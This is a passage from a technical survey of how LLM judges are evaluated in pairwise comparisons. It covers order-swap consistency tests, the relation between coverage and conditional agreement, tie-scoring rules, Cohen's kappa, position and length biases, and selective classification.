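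On that reading, dividing 24.4 by 67.4 gives a coverage of about 36%, and the identity gives an order-averaged accuracy of about 56%. The same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, using 65.6% and 57.6%, gives a coverage of about 88% and an order-averaged accuracy of about 64%. Selene leads by almost two points on order-stable verdicts but would trail by more than seven on order-averaged accuracy. These estimates are rough because they treat every pair outside the stable group as a split, and some of those pairs may have had no usable verdict.

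Mittal and colleagues conclude that the strongest judges do only 6 to 18 points better than random guessing. That range matches the highest conditional figures in their three coding tasks, so it describes only stable verdicts. Those judges' margins would be smaller over all comparisons. Selene's margin on chat-based questions, for example, would fall from 17 points to about 6.

### Where the identity fails

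The identity relies on one fact, that exactly half the verdicts on split comparisons are right. A more general version replaces the half with h, the share of right verdicts on all comparisons that aren't order-stable:

A = c·a + (1 − c)·h.

This version holds whenever every comparison has two scored verdicts, but it adds h as an unknown, so A and c alone no longer determine a.

If the judge may declare a tie, it can pick the right response in one order and call a tie in the other. In some of the furniture runs, the model could answer "Neither". When shown only the product class, it named a winner in one order on 177 of 1,000 pairs and was right on 87.0% of them. Requiring the same winner in both orders left 103 pairs and lowered accuracy to 84.5%, because 67 of the 74 removed verdicts (91%) had been right. Under forced choice, about half of the removed verdicts had been right.

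The check's effect on accuracy varied with the information shown. With all four kinds of information, the check reduced the number of decided pairs from 111 to 27 and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.9%. With names alone, it reduced the number of decided pairs from 171 to 119 and raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.8%.

With more than two options, a judge can pick one wrong response in one order and a different wrong response in another, so that neither verdict is right. Suppose a judge choosing among three responses has a coverage of 60%, is right on 80% of its stable verdicts, and guesses evenly among the three on the rest. Its order-averaged accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × ⅓, or 61.3%. Applying the two-option identity to this figure would give a conditional agreement of 68.9%, which is 11 points too low.

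Accuracy in one order approximates A only if about half the split comparisons are right in that order. This was true of the furniture data but may not be true of other data. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a set of coding tasks with known correct answers, tests each pair twice, once with the correct response first and once with it second. For some judges, the two accuracies differed by up to 14 points. With a 14-point difference, an evaluator who used only one order would misestimate A by 7 points and, at 70% coverage, conditional agreement by 10 points.

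**Missing verdicts.** A judge sometimes gives an answer that the evaluator's software can't read. Under forced choice, the accuracies in the two orders must add up to twice the both-orders accuracy plus the share of splits, but the JudgeBench results that Whitehouse and colleagues report suggest that unreadable answers can break this equality. The two sides are 116.9 and 116.8 for a small judge that the researchers rewarded for consistent verdicts, and 109.7 and 102.0 for the untrained Llama model.

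A likely explanation is that some pairs had a correct verdict in one order and no readable verdict in the other, so they added to the accuracy of one order without counting as splits. Conditional agreement then depends on the formula used. Dividing the untrained model's both-orders accuracy by its apparent coverage gives 52%, while the identity gives 58%.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) documents the problem in a comparison of accuracy in one order with accuracy after averaging both orders, where unreadable outputs count as errors. One judge, Qwen3.6, appeared to get significantly worse with averaging because it lost 67 pairs that it had judged correctly in the original order but whose swapped run failed. To use the identity, an evaluator therefore needs to know how many verdicts are missing and to calculate all three figures on the pairs with a readable verdict in both orders.

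## How ties change the figures

Many studies let the judge declare a tie, and many record an order-split verdict as a tie even if the judge never declared one. A recorded tie can therefore mean that the judge found the responses equally good, or that it picked a different winner when their order was swapped. People can also declare ties. The rules for scoring these cases can change a judge's agreement with people by 20 to 30 points.

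### The two setups in MT-Bench

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared judges with two sets of human votes, using a method that later studies still borrow. The first set was about 3,000 votes by 58 raters, mostly graduate students, on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The second was a sample of about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. The judges could declare ties. Each judge saw every comparison in both orders, and a response won only if the judge preferred it both times. Every other outcome counted as a tie, including a win in one order and a tie in the other, which JudgeBench would count as a win.

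In a separate test of how often the order mattered, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each first-part question twice, then asked three judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. The test is hard because even people sometimes can't tell such answers apart.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but its agreement with human votes stayed about the same. One of the examples showed a tie, and a tie in both orders counts as consistent, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-4 declaring more ties.

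Zheng and colleagues report the judge's agreement with people under two setups. S1 keeps every vote and treats a tie as a third possible verdict. S2 keeps only the comparisons on which both the judge and the person named a winner.

| Judge's verdicts over both orders | Human vote | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner twice | A winner | Agreement if the winners match | Agreement if the winners match |
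| Same winner twice | Tie | Disagreement | Left out |
| Split, or a tie in either order | A winner | Disagreement | Left out |
| Split, or a tie in either order | Tie | Agreement | Left out |

In the last row, a judge whose choice changed with the order gets full credit for matching a person who saw no difference. The forced-choice identity can't convert S2 into S1 because it gives a split half credit, while S1 gives it full credit or none.

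### Similar agreement on different numbers of votes

The Chatbot Arena results show how much the choice of setup matters. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the others.

| Judge | S1 agreement | S1 votes | S2 agreement | S2 votes | Votes retained | Same winner as the person, share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 3,066 | 87% | 1,944 | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 3,061 | 83% | 1,567 | 51% | 42% |
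| Claude | 53% | 3,062 | 84% | 1,475 | 48% | 40% |

Under S2, the three judges' figures are within four points of each other, but GPT-4's covers 63% of the votes and Claude's covers 48%. Zheng and colleagues noted that the judges' agreement was similar when ties were excluded, and that GPT-4 named a winner far more often and suffered less from position bias.

The first-part questions of MT-Bench are an even clearer example, because GPT-4 and Claude both score 85% under S2, but GPT-4 scores 66% and Claude 54% under S1. The S2 scores cover 859 of 1,343 votes for GPT-4 and 648 of 1,341 for Claude, so GPT-4 picked the same winner as the person about 730 times and Claude about 550 times.

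S1 also has a weakness, because it can credit a judge for a split when the person happened to see no difference between the answers. On the Arena votes, GPT-4 had about 1,960 agreements under S1. About 1,690 of them were matching winners, so the other 270 or so were matching ties. The same calculation gives about 350 matching ties for GPT-3.5 and 380 for Claude. The judges with fewer stable winners had more matching ties, and some of those ties were probably splits.

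S2 removes human ties and ties the judge declared, as well as verdicts that change with answer order, so the retained share doesn't measure order stability alone. The researchers also had GPT-4 score each answer separately. Order can't affect these scores, yet S2 retained only 1,761 of 2,968 Arena votes (59%), because the rest were human ties or had equal scores.

Human ties don't explain the differences between the pairwise judges. All three were compared with nearly the same human votes, so the number of human ties was about the same for each. Claude named a stable winner in 1,475 of the comparisons that humans decided, 76% as many as GPT-4's 1,944.

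Leaving out human ties also makes the test easier. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that, among model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes in Chatbot Arena, the median share of ties was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. S2 therefore tends to exclude close comparisons because of human ties as well as the judge's splits.

In *ReFigBench*, the judge's scores matched 72.4% of the human preferences that named a winner. Agreement fell to 51.2% when human ties were kept as a third verdict and the judge was counted as tying only if its two scores were exactly equal. The scores were rarely equal, so nearly all of the fall came from human ties. Counting score differences of up to two or five points as ties changed agreement little, to 52.6% and 50.9% respectively.

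### Comparing GPT-4 with a second human

The best-known result from Zheng and colleagues is that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-part comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Both are S2 figures, but GPT-4's 859 votes exclude the comparisons on which its winner changed with the order. The 479 pairs of human votes were not filtered this way because the researchers ran the swap test only on the language models, although people can show position bias too.

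With all votes included, GPT-4 agreed with experts 66% of the time and experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. On the second part of each question, GPT-4 is ahead under S2, at 85% to 82%, and behind under S1, at 66% to 67%. The four-point lead in the first part is less than two standard errors, even if we assume that all the votes are independent.

The way agreement is counted also favours GPT-4. Suppose two people vote for the first response and one votes for the second. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks the first response agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues describe this effect and also compare individual experts with the majority vote. Experts matched the majority 90% of the time under S2, which the researchers treat as the upper limit for GPT-4. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-4 predicted an expert's choice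 about as well as another expert did, where both named a winner, but it is too weak to show that GPT-4 did better.

Researchers still use these human figures as a benchmark. In *MindTailor*, Han, Cho and Bak (2026) studied automated replies to people seeking emotional support and compared judges with psychology experts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts 64% of the time with ties included and 74% without them. That is one point above the 2023 figure for human agreement with ties (63%) and seven points below the figure without them (81%). Neither comparison means much, because the 2023 raters voted on general chat answers, while Han and colleagues derived their human verdicts from experts' scores on a five-point scale.

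### Chance-corrected agreement with a third verdict

Percentages under S1 and S2 are also hard to compare because chance agreement differs. Two raters who choose at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three equally likely ones. Cohen's kappa is a measure that adjusts for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters voted independently but kept their own overall rates of each verdict (*AdversaBench*, 2026). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

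The correction depends heavily on those rates. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human labels on MT-Bench but had a kappa of only 0.51, which implies an expected agreement (Pₑ) of about 69%. If the expected agreement had been 50%, the same 84.9% would have given a kappa of 0.70. *AdversaBench* warns that kappa can collapse when one label dominates, even if the raters agree on the hard cases. Pₑ also changes with how often a judge declares a tie, and Ai and colleagues note that large differences in tie use affect both raw and corrected agreement.

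In this example, two judges each compare 100 pairs of responses for clarity, in both orders, and a missing verdict counts as a third category. Each judge has a stable winner on 50 pairs. Both judges have one on 30 pairs, and they name the same winner on 27 of those, or 90%. Only one judge has a stable winner on 40 pairs, and neither does on the remaining 30.

If "no stable winner" counts as a verdict, the judges agree on 27 + 30 = 57 of the 100 pairs. With each judge's winners split evenly between the two responses, chance agreement is 37.5%, so kappa is 0.31. On only the 30 pairs where both judges have a stable winner, kappa would be 0.80. The judges agree well on which response is clearer when both have a stable winner, but poorly on whether a pair has a stable winner.

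*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast when 21 language models compared about 50,000 pairs of responses. The judges chose an overall winner and also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. The main finding is a "hidden consensus", in which judges often agree about attributes even when they prefer different responses.

The researchers asked about each attribute in both orders and kept only the stable answers. They asked for the overall choice in one order only, so no such filter applied to it. For 19 of the judges, excluding two with severe position bias, the results were:

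| Attribute answers used | Agreement on overall choice | Agreement on attributes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable in both orders | 77.1% | 90.7% | +13.6 points |
| From one order | 76.7% | 76.5% | −0.2 points |

The advantage for attributes disappears without the stability filter. The 90.7% also covers only about 30% of the possible attribute comparisons, because both judges had to give a stable answer. If Cao and colleagues had filtered the overall choices in the same way, agreement on those choices would probably have risen too.

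When Cao and colleagues kept abstention as a third category, the order reversed, with a mean kappa of 0.425 for stable attributes and 0.491 for overall choices. Chance correction alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. If both directions were equally common, agreement of 90.7% for attributes and 77.1% for overall choices would give kappas of about 0.81 and 0.54, so attributes would still be ahead. Cao and colleagues conclude that judges disagree substantially about whether an attribute has a direction. They limit their finding of consensus to the answers that both judges could give reliably, and the data support that reading.

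### Tie rules in studies from 2026

The search-relevance study *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* gives its judges no tie option but records each split as a tie. Human assessors graded one passage in every pair as more relevant, so a tie never matches the label, and the study's main accuracy figure counts every split as an error. The next table shows that figure and conditional agreement for the 2019 test collection. The last column, calculated from the published figures, counts each split as half correct.

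| Judge | Splits | Splits as errors | Splits left out | Splits as half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 57.6% | 84.7% | 73.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 56.5% | 87.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.4% | 50.6% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 43.7% | 50.4% | 89.5% | 72.2% |

Llama is the best of the four judges when splits count as errors and the worst when they are excluded. When each split gets half credit, all four judges are within about two points of each other. Most of the apparent difference in accuracy under the other two rules comes from how often the judges split.

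One published tie rate looks unreliable. For Llama on the 2020 collection, the study gives 60.0% correct, 10.2% wrong in both orders and 23.8% tied, which add up to only 94%. Either some verdicts are missing or the tie rate should be close to 30%.

The study's confidence data cast doubt on its interpretation of a split as the judge treating the two passages as equally relevant. On around 75% of the split pairs, the model assigned more than 95% probability to its choice in both orders, even though that choice depended on the order. A judge that found the passages equal should have been unsure which to pick.

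*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead picks one of the two candidate solutions to a problem at random when the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree. The judge can return a verdict of no preference. When one candidate is better, the random pick earns half a point on average.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five current judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one human vote for a winner. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the results, but later dropped a sixth judge. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders and could declare a tie. A response won only if the judge chose it in both orders, and any other result counted as a tie.

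The median kappa between judge and human was 0.217, over three categories: first response, second response and tie. It ranged from 0.052 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.302 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Almost all the recorded ties were cases where the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had ties on 11.6% of comparisons. Its verdicts disagreed on 10.6%, so it declared a tie both times on only about 1%.

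Han and Kim had excluded human ties, so every judge tie automatically counts as a disagreement. This lowers kappa, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let t be the share of comparisons that end in a tie and a the share of the judge's winners that match the human vote. Observed agreement is then (1 − t)a. If each judge and the voters favour the two sides equally often, chance agreement is (1 − t)/2, and the formula for kappa becomes

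κ = (2a − 1)(1 − t) / (1 + t).

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the median kappa and a tie rate of 13.3%. The formula gives it a match rate of about 64% on the comparisons where it named a winner. Leaving out ties would raise its kappa only from 0.22 to about 0.28, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 0.30 to about 0.41. The tie rule therefore explains only part of the low agreement, and these judges often disagreed with the voters even when their choice was stable.

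Opus 5.5 was the most stable judge, with consistent verdicts across orders on 89.4% of comparisons, but Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed better with people. Haiku was consistent on 83.0% of comparisons and had a kappa of 0.266, compared with 0.202 for Opus.

The same ties have a different effect when Han and Kim use the verdicts to rank the nine chat models that wrote the responses, because each tie then counts as half a win for both models. The correlation between each judge's ranking and the human ranking still ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67, below the preregistered threshold of 0.8. Han and Kim call their tie rule one of several reasonable choices. They also caution that each human label is one website visitor's vote, so the low kappas reflect both judge errors and noise in the votes.

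## Which comparisons give stable verdicts, and how often those verdicts are wrong

Judges' verdicts change with answer order most often on close comparisons, so the comparisons with order-stable verdicts are not a random sample of the test set. A judge that is more sensitive to order gives stable verdicts on fewer comparisons, and those comparisons are easier on average. The identity shows how much accuracy rises as a result, but not which comparisons remain.

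### A bonus for the response in first place

Suppose a judge perceives a quality gap d between responses X and Y, where a positive d favours X, and adds a bonus b to whichever response comes first. X's advantage is then d + b when X comes first and d − b when Y does. If b is positive, X wins in both orders when d > b, and Y wins in both when d < −b. Between those limits, the first response wins each time, so the verdict changes with the order. The verdict is therefore stable only if |d| > b. For a judge that favours the second response, b is negative and the limit is |b|.

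*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to measure the bonus. Its judges gave verdicts from +2 (a strong win for the first response) to −2 (a strong win for the second). If the mean preference for a set of responses is q, the mean verdict is q + b in one order and −q + b in the other, so b is half the sum of the two means and q is half their difference. For example, means of 1.2 and 0.6 give a bonus of 0.9 and a preference of 0.3.

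Over 500 comparisons per judge, the bonus was −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, and +0.89 for Nvidia's Nemotron 30B. The researchers also had each judge compare thousands of responses with identical copies, where only position can produce a winner. DeepSeek and Qwen gave ties on more than 95% of these, and Nemotron on 42%. *BayesJudge* also found large differences between judges on the same summaries, with a fitted position effect of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favour the response in second position.

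A made-up test set of 400 comparisons shows how the bonus affects the score. It has 100 comparisons at each of four perceived gaps, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the reference label matches the better-looking response, which is 62%, 73%, 88% and 95% for these gaps. Three judges perceive the same gaps and differ only in their bonus.

| Bonus | Gaps with stable verdicts | Coverage | Order-averaged accuracy | Conditional agreement |
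|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| 0.75 | 1, 2 and 3 | 75% | 76.6% | 85.5% |
| 1.5 | 2 and 3 | 50% | 70.8% | 91.7% |

The judge with the largest bonus has the lowest accuracy over all comparisons. It has the highest conditional agreement only because its bias removed the closer comparisons from its stable set. On the 200 comparisons where all three judges are stable, they give the same verdicts, which are right 91.7% of the time.

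### Consistency on close and far pairs

Brocai and Becker tested whether judges are more likely to change their verdict when the order is swapped if the pair is close. They used texts whose quality gaps people had already measured: 200 school reading passages from a collection called CLEAR, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays with human scores. Six small models judged pairs of these texts in both orders. The next table gives the share of verdicts on CLEAR that stayed the same, for all pairs and for the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest human-measured gaps. The last column is the correlation between each judge's ranking of the passages and the teachers' ranking.

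| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Farthest quarter | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Every judge was more consistent on far pairs, and the same was true on the essays. The mix of pairs that produced stable verdicts also differed between judges. Pairs from the farthest quarter make up about 30% of GPT-5.4-mini's stable verdicts and 52% of Gemma-3-4B's, while pairs from the closest quarter make up 21% and 10%, respectively. Scoring both judges only on their stable verdicts would therefore give Gemma a much easier test.

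Low consistency did not always mean a poor ranking. Gemma-3-4B changed its choice on 78% of the CLEAR pairs, yet its ranking was about as close to the teachers' as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which changed its choice on 22%. Across the twelve combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on far pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for close pairs, and neither was statistically significant.

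Brocai and Becker's explanation is that an error on a close pair does little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible outcomes differ by the gap in strength, so reversing a verdict lowers the log-probability by 0.2 on a pair with a gap of 0.2 and by 3 on a pair with a gap of 3. They also simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs but erred on different pairs. The more errors fell on pairs with large gaps, the worse the ranking became.

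With only twelve points from six judges, the test was too small to confirm a correlation of 0.56, which could still be real. The study gives good evidence that instability on far pairs is a warning sign, but weaker evidence that instability on close pairs can be ignored, especially for a team choosing between two models of nearly equal quality.

The human gap is also only a proxy for the gap that the judge perceives. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured this more directly by testing typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When the probability of the chosen response was below 0.6, 30% of verdicts flipped after an irrelevant change to the prompt, compared with 3% when it was above 0.9. These figures pool position swaps with other changes, such as a claim that most people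 prefer one response. The prompts that flipped these models' verdicts also tended to flip those of ordinary language-model judges, so instability depends partly on the comparison itself.

Confidence is a less useful guide when a judge has a large bonus. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, the judges were highly confident in both orders on most of the pairs they split. The bonus model can produce this if the judge uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the first response's total advantage into a probability. With a perceived gap of zero and a bonus of 3, the judge gives whichever response comes first a 95% chance of being better, entirely because of its position.

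### Separating the effect of order from random variation

The bonus model assumes that the judge gives the same verdict every time it receives the same prompt. Many judges don't, so a swap test also removes comparisons on which the verdict changed by chance. Lukassen and colleagues separated the two by sending each original prompt twice and the swapped prompt once. They define the excess as the share of verdicts that change after the swap, minus the share that change after a plain repetition:

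excess = changed by swap − changed by repetition.

A judge whose verdicts vary only by chance has an excess of about zero. The next table gives the judges' results when they had to choose a winner in each of 439 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from public preference datasets.

| Judge | Changed by repetition | Changed by swap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4% | 41% | 37 points |
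| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | 26% | 21 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9% | 15% | 6 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9% | 15% | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4% | 7% | 3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 4% | 1 point |

Swapping the order changed 15% of Haiku 5.5's verdicts, but simply repeating the comparison changed 9%, so random variation could account for most of its lost coverage. An evaluator who saw only the 85% coverage might blame position bias and try to fix that instead.

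The excess can slightly understate the effect of order, because a random change can undo one caused by the swap. Suppose order alone would change 20 verdicts in 100 and chance alone would change 10, independently. Chance reverses about 2 of the 20 and changes 8 of the other 80, so the evaluator sees 26 changes and calculates an excess of 16. If order changes a share p of verdicts and chance changes a share r, the excess is p(1 − 2r). Correcting for this raises the estimate for Haiku 5.5 from about 6 points to 7. The excess is also an average over many comparisons, so the evaluator can't use it to tell whether chance or order caused a particular split.

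When Shaik and colleagues repeated the comparisons, none of their small judges' verdicts changed, so the excess was the full 19 to 47 points. Without repeated runs, an evaluator can still rule out random variation as the sole cause if a judge reverses more than half its choices when the order is swapped. If a judge picks one response with probability p in either order, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied this limit to four families of open models. The models reversed 55.4% of their choices overall, and Google's Gemma 2 reversed 78.8%. A rate below 50% could come from either random variation or the order of the responses.

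### How sensitive current judges are to order

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from the language-model judges of 2026. That is a fair description of their material, where GPT-4o had an excess of 21 points and none of the five newer judges exceeded 6 on the same pairs.

A study from a year earlier seems to show much worse results. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Its test suite, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while one capable model wrote all six in the hard version.

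Gemini-2.5-Pro was inconsistent on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones. GPT-5-Chat, the GPT-5 model in the results table, was inconsistent on 14.3% of the easy pairs and 43.6% of the hard ones. The "quarter" in the summary of the findings therefore fits Gemini but not GPT-5-Chat. All thirteen general-purpose models in the study did worse on the hard pairs.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The three most stable 2026 judges changed 4% to 7% of their verdicts after a swap, which is close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's 7.2% on easy pairs. Sage also lets the judge declare a tie, counts a change between a tie and a winner as inconsistent, and does not subtract random variation. Newer models are probably better, since the comparison with GPT-4o used the same pairs. But the low rates come from pairs where one response was already labelled as preferred, so they may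 not hold when a judge compares several answers from the same model.

Other results from 2026 show that the rate still depends on the judge and the task. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges on JudgeBench, where the same model wrote the right and the wrong answer in each pair. Haiku 5.5 changed 29.3% of its verdicts after a swap, compared with 15% in the study by Lukassen and colleagues, but the prompts also differed, since Subramanian's allowed no written explanation. GPT-5.6 changed 9.7% without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 changed only 1.4% to 2.6%. So a judge that reasons first can be very stable on problems with a checkable answer, even when the answers look alike.

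Judges are less stable on matters of taste. Ai and colleagues found an average swap error of 31.4% on advertisements in chatbot answers. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which compares research proposals, found consistency of 70.6% to 92.5% for ten judges and 45.0% for GPT-4o. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on responses in seven languages, with ties allowed. The judges kept 64.8% of their verdicts on average, but the group includes small and older models, so the average is weak evidence about the best ones.

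### Why a stable verdict can be wrong

A verdict that stays the same when the two responses are swapped can still be wrong. Treating it as correct assumes that it didn't survive the swap by luck, that it was based on the quality of the responses, and that the judge's criteria for quality match the reference label. A swap test gives some evidence about the first assumption and almost none about the other two.

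Swapping the order of the two answers once is a weak test even for detecting guesses. A judge that guesses at random will pick the same answer in both orders half the time, whereas one that guesses by always picking the first answer never will. Reducing position bias can therefore let more guesses pass the test, although repeating the comparison more times would catch many of the random ones.

The larger problem is that a response's own features, such as its length, move with it when the order changes, so swapping the order doesn't cancel a judge's bias toward them. Suppose a judge rates X above Y by 0.5 and adds a bonus of 1 to whichever response comes first. The verdict splits, because the bonus exceeds the gap and each response wins when it is shown first. Now suppose Y is also much longer, and the judge adds 2 for the extra length. The gap becomes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so Y wins in both orders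 and the filter keeps the wrong verdict.

Judges tend to prefer longer responses. In *PRIMEAPE*, they chose the longer response in 64.9% of cases, measured over both orders, compared with 60.2% for people. The gap of about 5 points is modest, and longer responses may often be better, since people favoured them too. But ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did.

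Subramanian found a larger effect on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. When the incorrect answer was more elaborate, the language-model judges lost 8.7 to 19.2 points of accuracy, even though the study averaged over both orders. Two typed decision models largely avoided this problem when they checked whether each response's final answer matched a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, instead of choosing the better response. The loss for one of them, Jev, fell from 12.9 points to 0.1. This method works only when there is a single correct answer.

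Emotional tone had an even stronger effect in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, in which GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one response in a pair to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. For the five 2026 judges, these rewrites changed 29 to 38 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the comparison did, while swapping the order of the responses changed at most 6 more. The rewrites may also have made some answers less clear, so a changed verdict was not necessarily a mistake. A swap test measures the effect of position, which has become small in these judges, but can't detect the effect of tone, which remains large.

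A judge may also favour responses from related models. Awuni and colleagues averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders and compared how different judges treated the same model family. On average, judges supported their own family's responses 6.7 percentage points more than judges from other families did. The preference remained when the researchers adjusted for human judgments of quality on a subset of the comparisons.

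### How many errors are left among stable verdicts

The figures from Lukassen and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often current judges are wrong in both orders. Under forced choice, half the verdicts on split comparisons are wrong, so the stable error rate is the overall error rate minus half the share of splits. The last two columns below use this calculation, but with accuracy on the original prompts instead of order-averaged accuracy.

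| Judge | Accuracy | Splits | Wrong in both orders, share of all comparisons | Wrong, share of stable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 41% | 24% | 40% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65% | 26% | 22% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72% | 15% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76% | 5% | 22% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 7% | 17% | 18% |

Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of comparisons in which the verdict changed with the order of the responses fell from 41% to 5%, but stable errors hardly changed. About nine in ten of GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong verdicts were the same in both orders, so a swap test would not detect them. Some of these may not be real errors. Lukassen and colleagues note that some of the rejected responses may be as good as the preferred ones, and a better judge would still disagree with those labels.

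On other material, splits are the main problem. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, judges of search results chose the less relevant passage in both orders on only about 4% to 10% of pairs in the 2019 collection, while their verdicts differed between the two orders on far more. By contrast, nearly all of ChatGPT's stable verdicts were wrong on the deliberately misleading pairs from the instruction-following study. An evaluator can't tell from stability alone which of these situations applies.

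A study of financial questions shows the same limit outside pairwise judging. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional exams and financial reports, each with a known correct answer. They then changed the questions in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the answer options, rephrasing the question or adding irrelevant text. They made three variants for each kind of change and measured how well the model's answers agreed across the variants and the original. They counted a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 as high consistency.

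| Group | Observations | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Keeping only the consistent answers lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. These answers still included 60% of all the errors, because they made up 89.7% of the observations.

In 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The threshold probably explains part of that figure, since one different answer among four would lower an entropy-based score well below 0.8. Raising the threshold to require perfect consistency didn't help much, as about 5% of all observations were still both consistent and wrong.

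A second model would not have caught all of these errors. On the questions that both models answered, Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which both were consistently wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced about 45. Some overlap is natural because certain questions are hard for any model. This overlap means that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

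Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) argue in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that a panel of judges may agree "for the same wrong reason". They model each verdict as a shared preference for one response, plus effects of the individual judge and of changes such as swapping the order of the responses. They describe the shared preference as the panel's consensus, not the correct answer, so judges in their model can be stable and unanimous about the wrong response. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the majority vote of 17 judges differed from the reference label 34% of the time. The researchers then used disagreement between judges, uncertainty and sensitivity to such changes to select the half of the comparisons that looked safest, and the majority vote still differed from the reference label on 19.5% of those.

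## Trading coverage for accuracy

An evaluator can use the swap test to decide when to abstain, accepting a verdict only if it stays the same after the swap. This raises accuracy on the accepted verdicts but leaves some comparisons without a verdict. Other abstention rules also trade coverage for accuracy, and some let the evaluator choose how much coverage to give up.

### Selective classification and its curve

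El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace classifiers that may decline to answer back to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. They define a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that answers each case and one that determines whether to accept the answer. Coverage is the share of cases that the second function accepts, and risk is the error rate among those cases. For a swap test, coverage is c and risk is 1 − a.

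The accuracy–coverage curve plots accuracy on the accepted cases against the share of cases accepted. At one end, the classifier accepts every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener focused on the other end, where it makes no errors. Their rule takes every candidate classifier that fits the training data and rejects any case on which the candidates disagree. It never errs on the cases it accepts, because they assume that one of the candidates is the true classifier. The swap test similarly accepts a verdict only when two runs of one judge agree, but both runs can be wrong.

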